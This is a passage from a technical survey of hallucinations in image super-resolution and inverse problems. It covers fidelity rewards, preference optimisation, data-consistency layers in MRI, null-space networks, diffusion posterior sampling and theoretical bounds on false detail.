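*Hallucination Score* tested what a fidelity reward should compare. Under its definition of hallucination, content that could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input always counts, and content that differs from the true image counts to the extent that a person would recognise it as anomalous. Invented bark on a tree may therefore pass, while a distorted face or unreadable lettering counts heavily. The definition of a Type II hallucination is stricter and would count the bark too.

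The 276 images rated by both people and GPT-4o came from three diffusion models, SeeSR, PASD and StableSR, with 92 from each. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human ratings, so it ordered the images similarly to people but far from identically. GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rate 12,000 outputs, 3,000 from each of those models and 3,000 from Swin2SR, a non-generative network. They looked for a measure that takes less compute and correlates with GPT-4o's ratings, but all the correlations were weak. The rank correlation was 0.25 for squared error, 0.22 for SSIM, 0.17 for LPIPS and 0.02 for DISTS, which, like LPIPS, measures distance between network features. The highest correlations were 0.33 for features from DINO, a vision network that learns from images without labels, and 0.35 for features from CLIP,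 which learns to match images with captions.

They nevertheless used these features as a reward, with AlignProp. For an output $\hat{x}$ and true image $x$, the reward was

$$r = \cos\left(g(\hat{x}), g(x)\right) + \lambda\, q,$$

where $g$ extracts the features, the cosine measures their similarity and $q$ is a term based on MUSIQ. They added the MUSIQ term because the DINO reward alone lowered perceived quality. The fine-tuning was light: 200 steps on 6,550 pairs of clean and artificially degraded images, with small add-on matrices trained in place of the full network.

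With DINO features and $\lambda = 0.05$, the average hallucination score on the main test set of degraded photographs rose from 2.99 to 3.85 for SeeSR and from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD. A score of 3 means mild hallucinations, 4 minimal and 5 none. MUSIQ also rose for both models. PSNR fell slightly, from 23.68 to 23.02 dB for SeeSR and from 23.55 to 22.52 dB for PASD. On two sets of real low-resolution photographs, PSNR fell further, by 1.3 to 3.0 dB, but the hallucination score still improved on both. A 3 dB drop doubles the squared error.

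An ablation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It repeats the training with parts of the reward changed, starting from SeeSR each time.

| Reward | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SeeSR) | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| DINO, last layer | 24.66 | 0.426 | 31.72 | 4.25 |
| DINO, intermediate layers | 23.51 | 0.251 | 62.45 | 3.91 |
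| DINO, intermediate layers, with MUSIQ at $\lambda = 0.05$ | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.33 | 3.85 |
| Pixel error | 25.94 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Pixel error, with MUSIQ at $\lambda = 0.001$ | 26.08 | 0.446 | 50.96 | 3.38 |
| Pixel error, with MUSIQ at $\lambda = 0.005$ | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

The model in the last row has by far the worst hallucination score in the table, 1.61, even though its PSNR of 25.63 dB and MUSIQ of 75.0 are both well above the original model's. Someone who checked only PSNR and MUSIQ would conclude that training had improved both fidelity and quality. Its squared error is only about 7% higher than that of the model whose reward used pixel error alone, while its MUSIQ is 31 points higher. Evidently, an image can contain a great deal of false content with only a small amount of pixel error, and including MUSIQ in the reward encourages the network to produce such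 content.

LPIPS did worsen, from 0.319 to 0.435. But it had also risen to 0.453 for the model trained on pixel error alone, which had a respectable hallucination score of 3.65. LPIPS penalised the blurred model and the hallucinating one about equally, so a designer could not have used it to tell which fault the model had.

The hallucination score has the opposite weakness. GPT-4o is instructed not to count blur or missing detail, so a model can score well by leaving detail out. DINO's last layer gave the highest score in the table, 4.25, with a MUSIQ of only 31.72. The intermediate layers scored lower but kept much more of the texture. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of quality.

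The evidence for improvement after fine-tuning comes only from GPT-4o's ratings, as the human ratings covered the original models. The researchers chose the DINO and CLIP features because these tracked GPT-4o's ratings, so some of the gain may be specific to that model's ratings. The score's definition also allows false details that are plausible enough to go unnoticed, and the researchers acknowledge that such details may remain in the outputs.

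### Preference optimisation for super-resolution

AlignProp follows the gradient of a quality score and can therefore move the network towards images that the score overrates. Preference optimisation has the model generate several outputs for one input and learns which of them scored better. For super-resolution the "preferences" usually come from automatic metrics, not from people. Diffusion-DPO learns from a better image $w$ and a worse image $l$ with the loss

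$$L = -\log \sigma\left( -\beta \left[ \left(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}\right) - \left(e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}}\right) \right] \right).$$

Each $e$ is the squared error in predicting the noise added to that image during training. The subscript $\theta$ marks the model in training, "ref" a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the model becomes better than the frozen copy at denoising the preferred image, relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the copy, much as a KL penalty does for language models.

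In *DP²O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated up to 64 outputs per input and scored each with nine learned metrics, three of them full-reference (including LPIPS) and six no-reference (including MUSIQ). Each group supplied half of the reward. In their examples, training on the full-reference metrics alone smoothed away detail, and training on the no-reference metrics alone produced hallucinated detail. Training on both kept the structure and added texture.

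Giving fidelity half of the reward did not ensure that fidelity improved. On RealSR, a benchmark of real photographs, the smaller of the two models improved on LPIPS but got worse on the other two reference metrics in its reward, and its PSNR fell by 1.1 dB. All six no-reference metrics improved. The normalisation may contribute to the loss of fidelity. For every metric, the best output in a group receives 1 and the worst receives 0, however close together they are, so a trivial difference in fidelity can count as much as a large one, and the weight given to a difference of the same size varies from image to image.

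Wu and colleagues also asked 10 people to compare outputs for 20 scenes. The participants preferred the fine-tuned version in 67.5% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger. They saw the low-quality input and the candidate outputs but not the true image, so the result is evidence of better perceived quality but only weak evidence of fidelity.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO-SR*, include PSNR in the reward for a model that restores an image in a single step. They divide each image into small patches and measure the complexity of the brightness changes in each patch. They then weight PSNR by the share of the image that is smooth, and weight the average of MUSIQ and MANIQA (another no-reference score) by the share that is detailed. The model generates six outputs for each input, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

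On RealSR, using only the PSNR part of this reward improved LPIPS from 0.2689 to 0.2642 but lowered MUSIQ from 69.06 to 67.68. Using only the no-reference scores raised MUSIQ to 69.80 but worsened LPIPS to 0.2866. Combining the two with content-based weights slightly improved both metrics, to an LPIPS of 0.2675 and a MUSIQ of 69.42. Fixed equal weights gave a marginally better LPIPS (0.2660) but a MUSIQ of only 68.42, so the adaptive weights mainly helped perceived quality. They put less weight on PSNR in complex patches, which suits foliage, where viewers tolerate invented texture. Small print is also full of complex patches, so it would get less weight on PSNR too. That looks riskier, because a wrong letter does real harm.

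Results on RealSR before and after fine-tuning allow a comparison of the three studies:

| Starting model | Fidelity part of the reward | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR | DINO features | 25.15 → 23.87 | 69.81 → 69.54 |
| PASD | DINO features | 25.75 → 23.45 | 62.52 → 68.98 |
| DP²O-SR, smaller model | LPIPS and two other learned metrics | 23.61 → 22.49 | 70.44 → 73.16 |
| DP²O-SR, larger model | LPIPS and two other learned metrics | 23.58 → 23.49 | 69.60 → 72.77 |
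| GDPO-SR | PSNR | 25.25 → 25.48 | 69.06 → 69.42 |

PSNR rose only where the reward included it, and there MUSIQ barely changed. Yi and colleagues report a PSNR about 3 dB higher than DP²O-SR's and conclude that their method is more faithful. The DP²O-SR scores they quote match those of the smaller DP²O-SR model. Their starting model was already 1.6 dB ahead of that model, so about half of the gap existed before any preference training.

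GDPO-SR's reward also resembles the combination of pixel error and MUSIQ that failed badly in the *Hallucination Score* ablation. LPIPS stayed level, so there is no sign of the same collapse. The training method may explain the difference. Choosing among a model's own outputs can exploit only the flaws in MUSIQ that those outputs happen to reveal, whereas following a gradient leads the model directly to such flaws. But PSNR and LPIPS are both poor measures of false content, so the results don't show whether GDPO-SR hallucinates less than the model it started from.

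Preference training can still give high rewards to images with visible artefacts because, according to *FinPercep-RM* (2025), quality models that give one score for a whole image tend to miss small local defects. The paper proposes a reward model that also maps where the defects are and how severe they are. This should help with smeared or distorted patches, but not with a crisp, incorrect digit, which has no visible defect and can be detected only by comparing it with the true digit.

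That comparison requires the true image during training. *RealSR-R1* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to the same task, lists this as a limitation because true images are hard to obtain for real low-resolution photographs. Researchers therefore often degrade clean photographs artificially, but the damage may differ from what a real camera produces. The fidelity term also operates only during training, so when the network enlarges a new photograph, the objective doesn't check whether the output is consistent with the input.

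## Forcing outputs to agree with the measurement

A fidelity term shapes a network during training, but it does not compare new outputs with the inputs that produced them. Data consistency supplies that comparison. An output $\hat{x}$ is data consistent if passing it through the forward operator gives back the measurement, up to noise. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, expect this of any reasonable method for scientific or medical imaging, and write it as

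$$\|A\hat{x} - y\|^2 \lesssim \delta^2,$$

where $\delta^2$ is the expected squared size of the noise. The check uses only the measurement and the operator, so a system can run it on every new scan without having the true image.

### Projection onto the measurement

Suppose a network receives the reading of 5 from the two-pixel camera and returns (9, 3). The average is 6, which is too high by 1. Projection makes the smallest change that restores agreement:

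$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} - A^\dagger (A\hat{x} - y).$$

The *pseudoinverse* $A^\dagger$ turns a measurement into the smallest signal that would produce it. For this camera it copies the measurement into both pixels, so the excess of 1 becomes (1, 1) and projection gives (8, 2), which fits the reading exactly. Projection lowers the squared error per pixel from 1 to 0 if the true image is (8, 2), but only from 37 to 36 if it is (2, 8). In the second case, the blurred image (5, 5), which also fits the reading, has an error of 9.

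The squared error of 37 is the sum of 1 in the direction that the camera measures and 36 in the null space. Without noise, projection removes the measured part and leaves the null-space part unchanged, so it never increases the squared error but can't correct mistakes that don't affect the measurement.

When the measurement is noisy, forcing exact agreement can be harmful. The extra sensor from the first section records one thousandth of the difference between the pixels, with noise of about 0.1. If the noise pushes its reading to 0.1, the only image that fits both readings exactly is (55, −45). A practical method has to tolerate disagreement about as large as the noise.

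### The data-consistency layer in MRI

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, known as *k-space*, instead of its pixels. Coefficients near the centre of k-space describe broad areas of light and dark, and those further out describe fine detail. To shorten a scan, the scanner records only some positions, a set called $\Omega$. Schlemper, Caballero and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Cascade of Convolutional Neural Networks for Dynamic MR Image Reconstruction*, put the recorded values back into the image with a layer inside the network. The layer works in three steps:

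1. It applies a Fourier transform to the network's image, which gives a predicted coefficient $s_{\text{cnn}}(j)$ at every position $j$.
2. At the recorded positions, it combines the prediction with the measured coefficient $s_0(j)$. Elsewhere it keeps the prediction.
3. It applies the inverse transform to return to an image.

The second step follows the formula

$$s_{\text{rec}}(j) = \begin{cases} s_{\text{cnn}}(j) & \text{if } j \notin \Omega, \\[4pt] \dfrac{s_{\text{cnn}}(j) + \lambda\, s_0(j)}{1 + \lambda} & \text{if } j \in \Omega. \end{cases}$$

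The weighted average is the value of $s$ that minimises $|s - s_{\text{cnn}}(j)|^2 + \lambda |s - s_0(j)|^2$. The noise weight is $\lambda = q/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $q$ is a constant the designer sets, so a cleaner scan gets a larger weight. If the network predicts 10 and the scanner recorded 4, $\lambda = 1$ gives 7 and $\lambda = 5$ gives 5. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the result approaches the recorded 4.

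All three steps are linear in the network's image, so training can pass gradients back through the layer. The layer multiplies the gradient by $1/(1+\lambda)$ at the recorded positions and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. As a result, training concentrates on the coefficients that the scanner did not record.

Schlemper and colleagues chained several small networks together, with a consistency layer after each. To test whether the intermediate corrections helped, they compared two designs of similar depth on heart scans with a third of the usual data. One had two blocks of five convolutional layers, each block followed by a consistency layer. The other had a single block of eleven convolutional layers and one consistency layer. The two-block design had clearly lower error on both training and test images, while the single block began to overfit after about 120,000 updates. The training set contained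 only 150 images from five people, which made overfitting more likely. Both designs had a consistency layer, so the test shows the benefit of correcting the image midway rather than of consistency itself.

With a sixth of the usual data, a chain of five blocks had a mean squared error of 0.0034, compared with 0.0063 for an older method based on dictionary learning. Both methods still lost a significant amount of anatomical structure. The layer preserves the data the scanner recorded, but at this sampling rate there was not enough data to recover that structure.

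Those experiments simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil. Most scanners have several, and each picks up nearby tissue more strongly. *Data consistency networks for (calibration-less) accelerated parallel MR image reconstruction* (Schlemper, Duan and colleagues, 2019) extended the layer in two ways. One version uses estimated maps of each coil's sensitivity to predict what that coil would record. The other reconstructs a separate image for each coil and needs no maps. With a sixth of the data, the version with maps had a higher PSNR on all five types of knee scan, by 1.3 to 5.7 dB. However, the maps are part of the forward operator, so errors in them become errors in the constraint.

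### Null-space networks

The MRI layer lets a network change the measured part of an image and then corrects it. Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2018), in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, designed a network that cannot change the measured part at all:

$$L = \mathrm{Id} + (\mathrm{Id} - A^\dagger A)\,N.$$

Here $N$ is an ordinary neural network, $\mathrm{Id}$ returns its input unchanged, and $\mathrm{Id} - A^\dagger A$ keeps only the null-space part of whatever $N$ proposes. Every pseudoinverse satisfies $A A^\dagger A = A$, so the proof takes one line:

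$$A L x = A x + (A - A A^\dagger A)\,N x = A x.$$

For the two-pixel camera, the input to $L$ is $A^\dagger y = (5, 5)$. Suppose $N$ produces the correction (4, −2), which would give (9, 3) if added unchanged. The projector subtracts the correction's average, 1, from both of its values, leaving (3, −3), so the output is (8, 2). The guarantee holds for any $N$, including an untrained one.

With noisy data, the input to $L$ comes from a classical method that inverts the operator stably, for example by discarding the directions that the instrument barely records. The output then fits the measurement exactly as well as that classical reconstruction does. Schwab and colleagues prove that the output converges to the true image as the noise falls to zero, if the classical method's settings adapt to the noise level. The proof assumes that small changes in the input to $N$ cause only proportionately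 small changes in its output, and that the true image belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, the set of images that the network produces from noiseless measurements.

The condition on $\mathcal{M}$ is hard to meet because the network gives one output per measurement, so $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one image for each measurement. If the network has learned to turn a measurement of 5 into (8, 2), then (2, 8) is not in $\mathcal{M}$. When (2, 8) is the true image, reducing the noise only brings the output closer to (8, 2), which is wrong.

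### How far trained networks depart from the data

Vella and Mota (2020), in *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems*, measured the inconsistency of two trained MRI networks, MoDL and CRNN. They then corrected each output $w$ by solving

$$\min_x \; \|x\|_{\mathrm{TV}} + \beta \|x - w\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = b,$$

where $b$ is the measurement and the total variation $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The solution has few edges, stays close to the network's output and fits the data exactly.

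| Network | Distance from the data, before → after | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL, brain scans | 0.31 → 0.0001 | 39.06 → 45.96 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| CRNN, heart scans | 2 × 10⁻⁶ → 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 24.08 → 25.45 | 0.71 → 0.76 |

The distances depend on the size and scale of the data, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows. MoDL already contained a block meant to enforce consistency with the data, but its outputs still departed from the data, and the correction raised its PSNR by almost 7 dB. CRNN fitted its data almost perfectly but produced much worse images, partly because its developers had trained the tested version on data from a single person. Close agreement with the data is therefore a poor indicator of overall quality.

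The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from consistency, because the correction also favours images with few edges and Vella and Mota did not compare it with a plain projection. They added no artificial noise to the test data, which helps a method that requires exact agreement with the measurement.

They offer a theoretical reason why training alone may not solve the problem. Suppose a network learns by minimising its own inconsistency, reaches an average of $\varepsilon > 0$ on the training set, and does worse by $c$ on new data. If the squared inconsistency never exceeds $C$, the probability that it is at least $\delta$ on a new input satisfies

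$$P \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{2(c + \varepsilon - \delta)^2}{C^2}\right)$$

for any $\delta$ below $c + \varepsilon$. The bound is usually weak. If the average inconsistency on new data is a tenth of the maximum, it guarantees only that about 2% of outputs are inconsistent. It also doesn't apply to a null-space network with noiseless data, whose inconsistency is exactly zero by construction.

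### Guidance in diffusion samplers

The methods so far return one image per measurement. Diffusion samplers can return many, because each run starts from different random noise. To steer the denoising steps towards a measurement, they use Bayes' rule to split each direction of movement in two:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and the gradients are with respect to $x_t$. The first term points towards more probable images, and a trained diffusion model supplies it without using the measurement. The second points towards images that fit the measurement better. It is hard to compute because the measurement depends on the clean image, and many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$.

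*Diffusion posterior sampling*, or DPS, approximates the second term with a single image. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, use the model's current estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$, in place of all the possibilities. Each step of the sampler then has two parts. In the prior step, the diffusion model proposes a slightly less noisy image $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$. In the measurement step, the sampler works out what the instrument would have recorded from $\hat{x}_0$ and shifts the proposal to reduce the mismatch:

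$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} - \zeta_t \nabla_{x_t} \left\| y - A(\hat{x}_0(x_t)) \right\|^2,$$

where $\zeta_t$ sets the size of the shift. If $\hat{x}_0$ is (9, 3) and the reading is 5, the gradient with respect to $\hat{x}_0$ is (1, 1), so the shift lowers both pixels equally and doesn't change which is brighter. (This ignores the way $\hat{x}_0$ itself depends on $x_t$, which a real sampler must also account for.) A perfect denoiser for the two-pixel world would leave the measurement step nothing to do. Its estimates would all be mixtures of (2, 8) and (8, 2), which average 5, so the prior step alone would choose between them.

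DPS nudges the image instead of projecting it, so it can handle noisy measurements and nonlinear operators but does not guarantee exact agreement with the measurement. It is also slow because the gradient must pass back through the whole diffusion model at every step, as *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) explains.

Other samplers impose the measurement more strictly. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (2022) sets the measured part of the clean estimate to $A^\dagger y$ at every step, so the diffusion model fills in only the null space. But according to *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026), measurement steps can push the sampler away from the kind of images the model learned, which makes it unstable and reduces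 fidelity.

*Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) treats each direction of the signal separately. The sampler uses the data for directions the instrument records clearly and the prior for those where noise overwhelms the reading. With the two-pixel camera and its extra sensor, the average would come from the data and the difference from the prior, which avoids the absurd result (55, −45).

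Denker and colleagues compared DPS and several other diffusion-based methods with simpler ones on computed tomography (CT). The simpler methods minimise the mismatch with the data plus a small learned penalty on unlikely images. Results varied among the diffusion methods, but as a group they were more sensitive to differences between training and test images, which could lead to deceptive hallucinations. Denker and colleagues consider the simpler methods more reliable for scientific and medical work, partly because those methods emphasise data consistency more.

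### Steadying the prior step

If false details enter through the prior step, a stronger measurement step may not remove them. Jin and colleagues therefore modify the prior step in a method called Robust Prior Update, or RPU. At each step, the sampler computes the move that the diffusion model proposes from $x_t$ and takes a short step in the opposite direction, to a nearby point $x_t^{\text{adv}}$. It then computes the model's proposed move from that point and applies this move at the original position:

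$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = x_t + \left( p_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}}) - x_t^{\text{adv}} \right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's sampled next image. The measurement step keeps its formula, although the clean estimate in it now comes from the model's output at the shifted point. The aim is a more cautious move that depends less on the exact position of $x_t$. RPU never tests whether a move is stable and then rejects it, however. It always uses the move from the shifted point.

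Jin and colleagues added RPU to DPS and tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces for each of three tasks. In box inpainting, the sampler filled in a missing square half as wide as the image. Three readers compared the outputs with and without the true image. The last two columns count the images on which a majority preferred RPU, a majority preferred DPS, or neither had a majority. The row for Gaussian deblurring gives the results of the reader study from the first section.

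| Task | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID | Without the true image: RPU / DPS / tie | With the true image: RPU / DPS / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box inpainting | 19.72 → 20.40 | 0.400 → 0.394 | 45.44 → 50.35 | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Gaussian deblurring | 17.71 → 17.84 | 0.462 → 0.455 | 33.54 → 36.61 | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Motion deblurring | 18.56 → 18.69 | 0.440 → 0.436 | 35.90 → 39.05 | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

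PSNR and LPIPS improved slightly on every task. When the true image was shown, readers who had a preference clearly favoured RPU, by 102 to 10 for inpainting. But at least 888 of the 1,000 images in every comparison were ties. In most of the individual ratings behind the ties, readers said that both outputs looked like the true image, even though a PSNR below 21 dB indicates large pixel errors. The readers were probably judging general resemblance, so the study may have missed small false details.

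FID worsened on all three tasks, and Jin and colleagues note that RPU's outputs can look slightly smoother. Moving along the perception-distortion curve towards the posterior mean would also lower error and reduce realism, so RPU may gain some of its fidelity simply by adding less detail. Comparing RPU with another way of smoothing DPS outputs, such as averaging several of them, would help to settle this. For inpainting, readers preferred RPU even without seeing the true image, so smoothing had not made its outputs look worse to them.

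The benefit was less clear on ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs. PSNR rose by at most 0.15 dB, and LPIPS and FID worsened on all three tasks. With the true image present, majorities preferred RPU on 8, 5 and 20 images in the three tasks and DPS on 3, 6 and 16, with at least 964 ties in each task. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### When the forward operator is wrong

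Every method in this section relies on the forward operator being right. Suppose the two-pixel camera weights the left pixel by 0.6 and the right by 0.4, but the software assumes equal weights. The true image (2, 8) then produces a reading of 4.4. If a network returned the true image exactly, projection would change it to (1.4, 7.4), and the consistency check would show a mismatch only for the true image.

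Errors like this arise in real instruments. A camera's motion blur varies from one exposure to the next, and CT depends on reference images that contain noise. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, include this uncertainty in the likelihood, the term that scores how well a candidate image explains the measurement. Let $\psi$ stand for the uncertain parameters of the operator, with covariance $\Sigma_\psi$, and let $\Sigma_e$ be the covariance of the ordinary noise. For a candidate image $x$, the likelihood uses the combined covariance

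$$S(x) = \Sigma_e + J_\psi(x)\, \Sigma_\psi\, J_\psi(x)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $J_\psi(x)$ measures how much the predicted measurement changes when the parameters change. A mismatch that plausible parameter errors could explain then receives a smaller penalty.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the left weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the right weight is one minus the left, and the sensor noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate (2, 8) predicts a reading of 5, which misses the actual 4.4 by 0.6. With fixed weights, the penalty is $0.6^2 / 0.1^2 = 36$. But a change in the weights alters the reading by six times as much, because the pixels differ by 6, so the combined variance is $0.01 + 36 \times 0.01 = 0.37$ and the penalty falls to about 1. The prior can easily outweigh that and choose (2, 8) over (1.4, 7.4). The flat image (5, 5) still receives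 a penalty of 36, because with equal pixels the weights make no difference to the reading. (The full likelihood also contains a term that discourages large variances.)

Shangguan and Goyal added this likelihood to existing diffusion samplers without retraining the diffusion models. The largest gains came in motion deblurring, where the DAPS sampler improved from 17.68 to 28.84 dB. The original version had used the average blur for every photograph. When given the exact blur for each one, it reached 30.65 dB. The average blur is a poor guess for any one photograph, so the baseline was weak, but two published methods that infer the blur from each photograph reached only 22.1 and 22.8 dB.

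Simply giving the data less weight was not as effective. On a smaller set of 16 photographs, Shangguan and Goyal increased the assumed noise equally in all directions. With the best setting, DAPS reached 24.41 dB, compared with 28.63 dB with the new likelihood.

Gains were much smaller where the operator was already well known, at 0.2 dB in CT and 0.01 dB in MRI, where the uncertainty was in the coil sensitivities. For BlindDPS, which already estimates the blur, the average quality of individual outputs in motion deblurring fell slightly, from 22.12 to 21.95 dB, although the image made by averaging its outputs improved. The new likelihood also increases running time, by a factor of up to three in most of the recorded cases and seven for DAPS in motion deblurring.

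The method requires a good description of how the operator might vary. In Gaussian deblurring, the gain persisted when the assumed mean or covariance was wrong by up to about 20%. Shangguan and Goyal did not test motion blurs from a different population than the one that supplied the statistics, such as those from an unfamiliar camera.

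## False details that agree with the measurement

Forcing an output to fit the measurement does not constrain its null-space component, even when the forward operator is exactly right. For example, (2, 8) and (8, 2) both give a reading of 5. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of false detail. *Intrinsic* hallucinations contradict the measurement, so a consistency check can catch them. *Extrinsic* hallucinations agree with it, so detecting them requires the true image or knowledge of the subject.

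Kim and colleagues made both kinds on purpose. They altered the DPS sampler so that chosen patches of a brain scan moved away from the true image while still fitting a simulated low-quality scan. Inside those patches, the mean squared mismatch with the measurement was 0.003, compared with 0.006 for ordinary DPS outputs. The false patches would therefore have scored better on a consistency check, even though their error against the true image was higher, at 0.041 compared with 0.022. Two experts tried to tell the manufactured hallucinations, of both kinds, from ordinary outputs and were right 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The altered sampler used the true image to steer away from it, so the experiment proves that such details exist but does not measure how often a normal sampler produces them.

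### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues turn their split between measured and null-space parts into two maps of an output's errors. The measurement map subtracts the stable classical estimate from the measured part of the output. The null-space map subtracts the null-space part of the true image from that of the output:

$$h_{\text{meas}} = A^\dagger A\hat{x} - A^\dagger y, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{x}_{\text{null}} \ne 0] \odot (\hat{x}_{\text{null}} - x_{\text{null}}).$$

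The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ switches the second map off at any pixel where the output has no null-space part. The classical estimate uses no prior, so Bhadra and colleagues wanted it to have no hallucinations. For the two-pixel camera, with (2, 8) as the true image, the maps look like this:

| Output | Total error | Measurement map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | (7, −5) | (1, 1) | (6, −6) |
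| (8, 2), the same output after projection | (6, −6) | (0, 0) | (6, −6) |
| (5, 5) | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (5.1, 4.9) | (3.1, −3.1) | (0, 0) | (3.1, −3.1) |

The last two rows show a weakness in the definition. Both outputs are blurred, but the tiny contrast in (5.1, 4.9) switches the map on, and nearly all of that output's blur then counts as hallucination.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated MRI with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 adult brain images and compared it with two methods that use no training data. On 69 similar images, the U-Net had visibly smaller null-space errors than the other two methods, which smoothed away fine structure. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, from different scanners, it lost this advantage and added false structures. In one adult image, all three methods showed the same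 false structure, which came from noise in the simulated scanner. It appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, so the maps separated errors caused by the prior from errors caused by the scanner.

The null-space map requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have. The measurement map can be computed without it, but is close to zero for any method that enforces consistency with the measurement.

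### Feasible sets and detail transfer

Without the true image, one can still ask which images might be the true one. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, start from a set $\mathcal{M}$ of realistic images and noise smaller than $\epsilon$. The *feasible set* of a measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced it:

$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \|A(x) - y\| < \epsilon\}.$$

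With almost no noise, the feasible set for a reading of 5 is (2, 8) and (8, 2). Its diameter is the greatest distance between two members, which is 6 if distance means the largest difference at any pixel. The *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter over all possible measurements ("kernel" is another word for null space). It is also 6 here, because 5 is the only reading the camera gives.

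*Detail transfer* is their formal version of a hallucination. A method transfers a detail $x_{\text{det}}$ to a true image $x$ if it reconstructs $x + x_{\text{det}}$ from a measurement of $x$. The full definition sets three conditions for a detail of size $\eta$ and a chosen set of noise values:

- The image with the false detail, $x + x_{\text{det}}$, is realistic.
- For all the chosen noise values, the output is within $\eta$ of $x + x_{\text{det}}$ and at least $\eta$ away from $x$.
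- For at least one of them, the output is exactly $x + x_{\text{det}}$, or includes it if the method returns several images.

If the true image is (2, 8) and a method always returns (8, 2), it transfers the detail (6, −6). A detail can also be an absence, such as healthy tissue where the patient has a tumour, so this definition covers erased lesions, which the DREAM definition leaves out.

Iagaru and colleagues then prove when this happens. Their result assumes a consistent method with realistic outputs and an $\eta$ of at most half the size of the detail. Such a method transfers the detail to $x$ if and only if it reconstructs $x + x_{\text{det}}$, the image that really has the detail, perfectly for at least one of the corresponding noise values and with an error of at most $\eta$ for all of them.

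The reason is that two different images can give the same measurement:

$$A(x) + e = A(x + x_{\text{det}}) + e', \qquad e' = e - \left[A(x + x_{\text{det}}) - A(x)\right].$$

The method receives only the total, so it gives the same output in both cases. The two images are at least $2\eta$ apart, so an output within $\eta$ of the image with the detail is at least $\eta$ from the image without it. For a consistent method, the detail can change the measurement by at most $2\epsilon$, so the noise can hide it.

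This gives a test that doesn't require knowing the true image behind a new scan. A researcher can take a known image that the method reconstructs well and look for a realistic image that lacks one of its details but gives nearly the same measurement. If such an image exists, the method would falsely add the detail when reconstructing it.

### A ceiling and a floor

If a method's output is always realistic and consistent with the measurement, its error can't exceed the worst-case kernel size. The output and the true image belong to the same feasible set, so the distance between them is at most that set's diameter. This limit depends on both properties. For example, an output of (−20, 30) fits the two-pixel camera's reading but isn't realistic, and it differs from the true image (2, 8) by 22 in each pixel.

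There is also a floor. Pick the two images in a feasible set that are farthest apart, at a distance $D$. No output can be closer than $D/2$ to both of them. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a realistic method will transfer details of any size $\eta$ below $D/2$, for at least one image in the set, if either of the following is true:

- It is too sure: it is consistent, and all its outputs for that measurement lie within $\eta$ of one another. A consistent method that returns a single image always meets this condition.
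- It is too stable: as the noise varies, its outputs all stay within $\eta$ of one image.

For the two-pixel camera, $D/2$ is 3. Lowering this floor takes more informative measurements, less noise or a narrower range of possible images. Better training can't lower it.

A method can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up realism. The blurred output (5, 5) has an error of 3 whichever image is true, the smallest possible worst-case error. A sampler that returns both (2, 8) and (8, 2) also avoids the conclusion, since its outputs are 6 apart, but this helps only someone who sees both outputs.

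The theorem guarantees that some possible image will cause a failure, but it doesn't give the probability of that failure. If (8, 2) were nine times as common as (2, 8), a method that always returned (8, 2) would be wrong only one time in ten, yet the ceiling and floor would be the same as with equal odds. They describe the worst case, and a hospital would also want to know how often it occurs.

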